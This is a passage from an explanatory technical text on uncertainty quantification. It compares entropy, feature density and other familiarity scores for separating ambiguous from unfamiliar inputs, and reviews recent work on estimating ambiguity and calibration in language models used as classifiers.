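To test the method, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which contains equal numbers of ordinary MNIST digits and generated ambiguous ones. A network blended pairs of digits, and the researchers drew several labels for each blend from the probabilities given by an ensemble of classifiers. They trained three networks on this mixture and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The table shows how well each measure separated clothing from digits.

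| Network | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| VGG-16 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.83 | 0.999 |

Entropy worked about equally well in all three networks, and many clothing images had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. Density worked almost perfectly in the network designed for it but worse than entropy in LeNet, so adding a density score to an existing classifier may not help.

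Density was also better for choosing which images to label. From a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits, choosing the least familiar images gave 70% accuracy with 240 labels. Choosing the images with the highest entropy never gave more than about 50%, because it wasted labels on ambiguous digits.

Dirty-MNIST makes ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs look easier to tell apart than they usually are. The unfamiliar images are of clothing, which looks very different from handwriting. Its creators also removed blended images on which their ensemble disagreed, to get rid of junk, and this probably removed images that were both ambiguous and unfamiliar. Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images have labels that are not ambiguous.

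The advantage was smaller when the unfamiliar images were more similar to the training images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, density raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.89 to 0.91. On ImageNet-O, which contains images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, density scored 0.59 with one residual network and 0.63 with another, while entropy scored 0.51 and 0.50. That test is unusually hard because the images were selected because a network had classified them confidently. But a badger shown to a classifier of dogs and foxes is probably closer to this case than to a shirt shown to a classifier of digits.

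### The dispute over entropy and unfamiliar inputs

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that a single network's entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In their proof, they compare two inputs for which an ensemble's averaged prediction has the same entropy but its members disagree by different amounts. The members' mean entropy equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the mutual information, which measures disagreement. The mean is therefore lower for the input that causes more disagreement, so at least one member must give that input lower entropy than the other.

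Suppose the agreement example from the section on ensembles comes from an ambiguous photograph and the conflict example from an unfamiliar one. The models' average prediction is the same for both photographs, but each model's entropy is 1 bit for the first and 0.08 bits for the second. Someone who had trained only one of these models would think the unfamiliar photograph was much clearer.

The paper also states the conclusion without requiring the averages to have similar entropy, and that version is false. Suppose two models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) for an unfamiliar photograph, and both predict (1, 0) for a clear, familiar one. The models disagree more about the unfamiliar photograph, but both also give it higher entropy. The proof therefore shows that entropy can fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, but it doesn't show the same for unfamiliar and clear inputs.

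Pearce and colleagues reply similarly, attributing most of the conflict to overly strong wording and different test data. They accept that entropy varies more between networks on unfamiliar inputs, but expect it to be higher on average. In the studies they reviewed, softmax-based scores usually detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, and purpose-built methods typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points. Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.84 even on Dirty-MNIST.

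Because predictive entropy mixes uncertainty from ambiguity with uncertainty from unfamiliarity, it can't measure either one by itself. Its failure to isolate ambiguity matters more when flagging ambiguous labels. In DDU, entropy is a reasonable measure of ambiguity only because the density check has already removed most of the unfamiliar inputs.

High entropy can mean that an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar, and which is more likely depends on the data. Pearce and colleagues suggest looking at accuracy, because a classifier can't be highly accurate if many of its inputs are ambiguous. For example, if a classifier is right on 99% of held-out inputs, at most about 2% of them can be even splits between two labels, since even the best possible classifier would get half of those wrong. If it then flags 10% of new inputs as highly uncertain, most of the flags probably have a cause other than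 ambiguity.

### Feature distance and other familiarity scores

Besides the ambiguous images described earlier, Weiss and colleagues tested supervisors on three kinds of unusual input: invalid (pictures of clothing shown to a digit classifier), corrupted (distorted digits) and adversarial (digits altered to fool the network). The table shows how well four scores separated each kind from ordinary digits. MDSA measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples in the predicted class, allowing for how much those features normally vary.

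| Score | Ambiguous | Invalid | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Entropy was the best of the four at finding ambiguous digits, but MDSA was much better than entropy at finding everything else. An AUROC of 0.31 means ambiguous digits usually looked more typical than ordinary ones. The training set included thousands of similar generated images, which probably vary less than real handwriting.

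Familiarity scores can fail on some kinds of unfamiliar input. The autoencoder flags images it can't rebuild accurately. When trained on digits, it detected clothing perfectly, but when trained on clothing, it detected digits with an AUROC of only 0.49, perhaps because digits are simple enough to rebuild without training on them. MDSA scored 0.95 on that second test. A garden camera's familiarity score therefore needs testing on the unfamiliar inputs likely to occur there, such as badgers, hedgehogs and a dirty lens.

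### Robustness as a warning sign

The March 2026 paper *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* tests a local robustness score as another warning sign. The score measures how much the model's parameters can be perturbed before the predicted class changes. A confident prediction that changes after a small perturbation deserves less trust than its maximum probability suggests.

The paper compares eight scores on 14 small tabular datasets. For each score, it rejects the least reliable predictions first and averages the accuracy on the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. Maximum probability and entropy gave almost the same results. In the standard setting, they tied on all ten two-class datasets, because they always rank two-class predictions identically, and differed by at most 0.007 on the other four.

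Local robustness was the best score on six datasets with one type of classifier and on seven with another. Only the first type was also tested with just 50 training examples and a fifth of their feature values corrupted, and there local robustness was best on nine datasets. The gains were sometimes large. In predicting whether students would pass mathematics, local robustness scored 0.962 with the second type of classifier, while maximum probability and entropy both scored 0.777. But on a heart dataset with the first type, local robustness scored 0.892 and the other two both scored 0.946.

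These tests measured how well each score found mistakes, so they don't show which one best detects ambiguity. Robustness also doesn't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. When cat and dog are exactly tied, the slightest perturbation changes the prediction, whether the picture is ambiguous or just unlike the training data. The paper suggests extending local robustness to image classifiers but doesn't test this.

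### A diagnostic order

Familiarity should come first, because entropy is hard to interpret on unfamiliar inputs. The following order uses the garden camera again.

1. **Check familiarity.** Set the density threshold on held-out photographs, since a network usually fits its training photographs more closely. If the threshold marks the least familiar 1%, it will mark about 100 of 10,000 ordinary photographs. If it marks 400 in a month, something has probably changed, such as the season, the camera or the animals.

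2. **Read the ambiguity score.** For the familiar photographs, use the calibrated maximum probability or entropy with the threshold chosen earlier.

3. **See whether the score falls with more training data or a stronger model.** If there is no new data, train one model on half the existing data and another on all of it, then compare their scores for the same flagged photographs. If the entropy of a photograph drops from 0.95 bits to 0.20, the first model probably had its boundary in the wrong place.

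4. **Collect repeat labels for a sample.** Include some photographs with confident predictions, because the earlier steps can't find an ambiguous photograph that the classifier treats as familiar and clear.

The third step needs a comparison group. On Dirty-MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues found that density rose as they enlarged the training set, while entropy stayed roughly the same, as it should if it measures ambiguity. But in a CIFAR-10 experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues, mean entropy fell sharply with more data. We should therefore recalibrate both models and compare the fall in the score with the fall on photographs that annotators are known to disagree about. A score that stays high doesn't prove that the input is ambiguous, because more data won't help the model classify hairless cats if none of the new photographs show them.

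The first two steps put each photograph in one of four groups.

| | Spread-out prediction | Confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Probably ambiguous, like a dusk outline. Report the likely labels or use another sensor, and continue with steps 3 and 4. | Probably clear, like a cat in daylight. Accept the answer, and collect repeat labels for a small random sample. |
| **Unfamiliar** | Unclear why, as with a hairless cat. Ask a person for the label, and add similar photographs to the training set. | Possibly a confident mistake, like a badger called a dog. Withhold the answer until a person has checked it, and consider adding a class. |

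Weiss and colleagues give a medical example of why the response should depend on the cause. If an ultrasound image shows an implant that the classifier has rarely seen, an expert should label it, and it can then go into the training set. If the image is of a familiar kind but doesn't contain enough information to show whether the patient has cancer, the system should report probabilities, which can help the patient decide about further tests. If the image is not an ultrasound at all, the system should make no prediction and raise an alert.

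A photograph can also be both unfamiliar and ambiguous, such as one of a hairless cat at dusk. The familiarity check sends it to a person, who may not be able to identify the animal either. A single label would not show that uncertainty, so unfamiliar photographs that look unclear need several independent labels before they go into the training set.

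## Language models used as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier when someone gives it a text and asks which label applies. It has no output layer with one score per class, so we build the predicted distribution from the text it produces. We can then compute maximum probability and entropy as before, as long as we group answers that mean the same thing. In recent tests, however, the spread of a model's answers was a poor sign of whether a question was ambiguous.

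### Three ways to obtain a class distribution

A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If a prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, we can take the probabilities of the tokens "positive" and "negative" and divide each by their sum. For longer labels, the prompt can list the options as A, B, C and so on.

Dividing by the sum hides the probability on all the other tokens. Here are two reviews for which the result is the same.

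| Next token | Review 1 | Review 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| "negative" | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| "mixed" | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Anything else | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| After dividing: positive, negative | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 |

Both reviews get a maximum probability of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.97 bits, although neither option suits the second review. A review can even look unambiguous when the options fit it badly. If "positive" had a probability of 0.095 and "negative" 0.005, dividing by their total of 0.1 would give 0.95 and 0.05, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The options' total probability before division is therefore worth recording. If it is low, the prompt needs changing or the list needs another class.

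Another method is to sample many answers to the same question and count how often each label appears. This works even if the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, drew 20 answers per question and mapped each one to a class. One minus the largest share is the estimated error rate of the most common answer, as in Chow's rule. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, since the measured share of a label with a probability of 0.6 is typically off by about 0.11. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 turns a 0.9 to 0.1 split between two one-token labels into 0.96 to 0.04, so measuring the model's own distribution requires a temperature of 1.

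The model can also state probabilities in words. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann give the example of a forecast with an 80% chance of sun, 15% of cloud and 5% of rain, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Stated probabilities vary from one response to the next, so the researchers averaged them over 20 responses. On questions with several right answers, averaging reduced the KL divergence from the reference distribution by 22% to 31% compared with a single sampled response. The divergence was still very large, probably because a list that omits a right answer gives it a probability near zero.

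### Semantic entropy

When a language model answers in free text instead of choosing from fixed labels, it can split probability between different wordings of the same answer, which lowers the maximum probability and raises the entropy. Suppose a model reads a description of an animal and answers "fox" with a probability of 0.45, "it's a fox" with 0.45 and "dog" with 0.10. If we treat the three answers as three classes, the maximum probability is 0.45 and the entropy is 1.37 bits. If we combine the two fox answers, the maximum is 0.90 and the entropy is 0.47 bits, so 0.9 of the original 1.37 bits came from uncertainty about the wording.

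Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, removes this part in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a second model to check whether each answer implies the other, and group those that imply each other in both directions.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or count the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of the group totals.

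The largest group total is the matching version of maximum probability.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped. "Red fox" implies "fox" but not the reverse, so the second step keeps them apart, which is right only if the species matters. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instead used a strong model to reduce each answer to a short standard form. When the classes are known in advance, mapping every answer to one of them is simpler and safer than comparing pairs.

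Some studies skip the grouping and use maximum sequence probability, the probability of the most likely complete answer. It is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so it tends to fall as answers get longer. If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.60.

### Preference training and reasoning

Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are often well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four question sets. They sampled answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the samples with how often its answer was right. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned before answering. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably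 calibrated.

Their explanation extends the argument by Błasiok and colleagues that no easy change to a well-trained classifier would reduce its loss. If a model gave its top answer a probability of 70% but was right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss. To learn this correction, the model must be able to predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with that answer. This is easy for a short answer, but hard when the answer depends on reasoning that the model has not yet written. The test concerns only the top answer, so it supports using maximum probability more than using entropy.

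Most chatbots have gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Suppose 60% of people call a review positive, and a model gets a point whenever it agrees with a randomly chosen person. Always answering "positive" averages 0.60 points, while answering in proportion to people's views averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training for reward therefore favours giving the same answer every time, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns "positive" a probability of 60%. Similarly, Toney and Wails argue in *Certain but not Probable?* that when outcomes are random, a model's token probabilities should match the theoretical chances.

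Reasoning also changes what the probabilities of the answer tokens measure. If 60% of a model's chains of reasoning end in the answer that a review is positive and 40% in the answer that it is negative, the answer token after each chain may have a probability of 0.99. The entropy after any one chain is then 0.08 bits, but the entropy of the average distribution over many chains is 0.97 bits. As with disagreement between the members of an ensemble, measuring the disagreement between chains requires several complete runs.

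### Comparisons with annotators' votes

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict how annotators' labels would split. They used five datasets about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, turning each into a choice between two labels. They measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one label. With two labels, this is half the Gini score and ranks items by uncertainty in the same order as entropy and maximum probability do.

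Stated probabilities tracked human disagreement better than sampled ones in 95% of 120 paired comparisons, though sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. However, the two methods used different prompts. For stated probabilities, the model estimated the share of annotators who would choose a label. For sampling, it answered ten times with the label it judged humans most likely to choose. A model that followed the sampling prompt perfectly would give the same answer all ten times even if annotators were split 60/40. The result is therefore a good reason to ask for the share directly, but weak evidence against sampling in general.

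Training a language model to reason towards a single correct answer seems to destroy information about annotator disagreement, though reasoning itself doesn't always do so. Ni and colleagues compared models trained on problems with verifiable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On items that deeply divided annotators, the reasoning models' distributions were closer to the votes than the chat models' were in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample of items the figure was 62%, perhaps because annotators mostly agree on such items and a sharp prediction does well there. Asking the ordinary chat models to think step by step brought their distributions closer to the votes in 70% of comparisons on the items that divided annotators.

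### Tests with exact probabilities

Votes only estimate the true label distribution. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by simulating the cases. In its peer-review task, a fixed rule determines whether a committee accepts a paper, based on the paper's qualities and a random adjustment. The model reads a memo that leaves out some of these facts. Summing over all the hidden possibilities that fit the memo, weighted by their probabilities, gives the exact chance of acceptance, which is 0.86 for one memo. Two other tasks concern loan defaults and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret.

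Sixteen models received 25 memos with known outcomes and were asked for probabilities on new memos. GPT-5.6 Terra's probabilities were closest to the exact values in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were closest in the other two tasks.

With 50 example peer-review memos instead of none, the KL divergence from the exact probabilities fell from 0.36 to 0.29 bits for Jev, a model specialised in decisions, but rose from 0.29 to 0.59 bits for GPT-5.6 Luna. A model would make an error of about 0.29 bits by giving a probability of 0.57 to a memo whose exact probability is 0.86. Always stating the overall acceptance rate, 24.1%, would give an error of 0.80 bits minus the average true entropy of the memos, so it isn't clear that Luna's 0.59 was better than ignoring the memos. Even current models' stated probabilities are worth checking before they are used to compute an entropy.

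### Questions with several right answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied factual questions with more than one right answer. They took questions from two existing sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated an answer distribution for each from how often Wikipedia mentions the facts together. For a request to name one princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and an entropy of 0.91 bits.

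They then tested whether uncertainty scores could identify the questions on which a model's distribution was far from this reference. The table shows the chance that a score ranks two questions in the right order, across six models, where guessing would score 0.5. They treat TriviaQA, a quiz set, as having one right answer per question.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
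| Maximum sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

High entropy is a good warning of error when only one answer is right, because a spread-out prediction must then be wrong to some degree, but when several answers are right, the same spread may be correct. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the prediction alone can distinguish these cases. The true distribution might equal the prediction, making the error zero, or the class with the lowest predicted probability might always be right. With K classes, that probability is at most 1/K, so the error, measured as KL divergence, would be at least log₂ K bits. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores were even inversely related to error, with low entropy accompanying large errors.

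The proof is sound, but the reference distributions are debatable. Wikipedia mentions Elsa twice as often as Anna, so the reference distribution gives "Elsa" a probability of two thirds, but a model asked to name one princess doesn't need to match that ratio. If it always answers "Elsa", it is always right, yet it counts as badly mistaken against this reference. Tomov and colleagues got similar distributions from other text collections, which shows that their counts are stable but not that they are the right target.

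*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original question set, reached a more favorable conclusion about entropy. According to a later summary in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), it found that entropy and answer consistency still indicated a model's own uncertainty when a question had several right answers. But the models had to list all the right answers at once, which is a different task from choosing one. *MAQA* also includes an example in which the fifth token's probability stays below 0.001 on a question with several answers, so a right answer can have a token probability close to zero.

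### Ambiguity and error prediction

Staliūnaitė and colleagues asked whether separate information about ambiguity helps predict a model's mistakes. They used three question sets:

- AmbigQA, in which people marked the ambiguous questions. One asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, which could be an anagram or dyslexia.
- TriviaQA, for which a language model marked the questions that leave something unspecified.
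- NCQA, a small set of yes/no questions, many with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages.

The six uncertainty scores were maximum sequence probability, semantic entropy, semantic energy, CoCoA, SAR, and a measure of how much a model's answers change when the prompt includes its earlier answers. Semantic energy is a variant of semantic entropy that uses the model's raw output scores. CoCoA combines the probability of the main answer with its similarity to the other answers. SAR gives more weight to the words that contribute most to the meaning.

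None of these scores detected ambiguity well. On AmbigQA, with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy and maximum sequence probability both separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Using the model's internal activations instead gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, so the activations contain information about the question that is missing from the spread of the answers.

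A small network predicted errors from one or more of the scores. Another version combined two such networks, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones, using either the true ambiguity labels or an estimated probability of ambiguity. The table shows results for Qwen3 14B on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting all the wrong answers first.

| Score | AmbigQA: alone | With true labels | With estimates | TriviaQA: alone | With true labels | With estimates |
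|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Change after repeated prompting | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Maximum sequence probability predicted errors better than semantic entropy on both sets. Adding ambiguity estimates nearly closed the gap.

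Staliūnaitė and colleagues think the estimates often beat the true labels because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. I doubt this explains all of it. On TriviaQA, the true labels slightly lowered the repeated-prompting score's result, while the estimates nearly tripled it. The estimates probably added other information about errors, perhaps from features the score lacks. The gain from the true labels is therefore a better guide to how much knowing about ambiguity helps. For all six scores together, that gain was 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA.

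The TriviaQA labels are also doubtful. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, but their accuracy figures for ambiguous, clear and all questions are consistent only if the labels mark nearly half as ambiguous. The gains were much larger on NCQA, where true labels raised the result for all six scores from 0.499 to 0.967. But if both "yes" and "no" count as right, every answer to an ambiguous question is correct, so the label largely reveals whether the model's answer is correct. Qwen3 14B made only eight mistakes on the 100 test questions.

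### Different readings and different answers

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of a question and has the model answer each one, to separate ambiguity in the question from what the model doesn't know. The mutual information between the clarifications and the answers measures ambiguity rather than epistemic uncertainty, because the ensemble varies the reading of the question instead of the model.

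The question "When did *The Office* end?" could refer to the American or the British series. If a model answers 2013 for the American series and 2003 for the British one, each with certainty, the average of the two predicted distributions has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mean of their entropies is zero. The estimated ambiguity is the difference, 1 bit. But if the model has learned nothing about the British series and answers 2013 for both, the estimate is zero.

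Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue against using a model's answers to measure ambiguity. They prove that if each reading leads to a single, different answer, the spread of answers equals the spread of readings, so the answers add no information. Otherwise, the answers can be misleading.

A model's answers can agree even when a question is ambiguous, because different readings can have the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether we measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Answers can also vary when the question is clear, because one reading can have several correct answers. Many different SQL queries can satisfy a clear request for a database query, and a model that writes a different one each time looks uncertain about what the user meant.

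If every reading of a question leads to the same label, the label is not ambiguous, and a classifier's low entropy is correct. Nahum and colleagues accept this when only the immediate answer matters, but point out that the difference between the readings can become important later in a conversation.

One alternative to measuring entropy over answers is to generate clarifications of the input, merge those with the same meaning, optionally weight each by its plausibility, and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. Across three test sets, this method's average AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. Most of the advantage came from the database questions, while on AmbigQA the two were almost tied, at 0.670 and 0.667. Efficiency is a stronger argument for the new method, which needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.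 An AUROC of 0.63 is still too low to rely on for individual questions.

Both approaches can detect only the readings that the clarifications cover. If the clarifications mention only the American series, neither approach will find a second reading. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) argues that generating paraphrases, answers or clarifications can settle on one reading and remove the ambiguity before anyone measures it.

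A user also can't tell from a score for the whole question what to clarify. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, divide the ambiguity among phrases. Their example is a man in a suit who walks into a bank, where "the man" could be a robber or a customer and "the bank" could be a riverbank. Calling the man a bank robber also settles what "the bank" means. Suppose there is 1 bit of uncertainty, and clarifying either phrase alone removes all of it. If we measure how much uncertainty each phrase removes after the other has been clarified, both score zero. Lee and colleagues average over every order of clarification, which gives each phrase 0.5 bits, so the scores add up to the total. The method measures ambiguity through answers, so the objections by Nahum and colleagues apply to it too.

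### Disagreement between models

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero, however we group its answers. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) look for such errors by comparing the model with five others of similar size. They measure how much its answers differ in meaning from the other models' answers, then subtract how much its own answers differ from each other. If a model names the same year ten times while the others name different years, its own answers don't differ, so nothing is subtracted and the measured disagreement stays high.

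The tests covered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers with the least spread, disagreement between models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Adding this disagreement to a model's own spread, with the same total number of samples, improved the average AUROC for detecting errors on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On a set of factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older commercial models.

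The method works best when there is one right answer. Good summaries of the same article can differ widely, so disagreement between models is a poor measure of a summary's quality. Consistent with this, Tomov and colleagues found that mutual information across three models worked well on TriviaQA but was no better than guessing on MAQA. When several models confidently give different answers, a person still has to check whether the question has more than one right answer before treating the disagreement as a sign of error.
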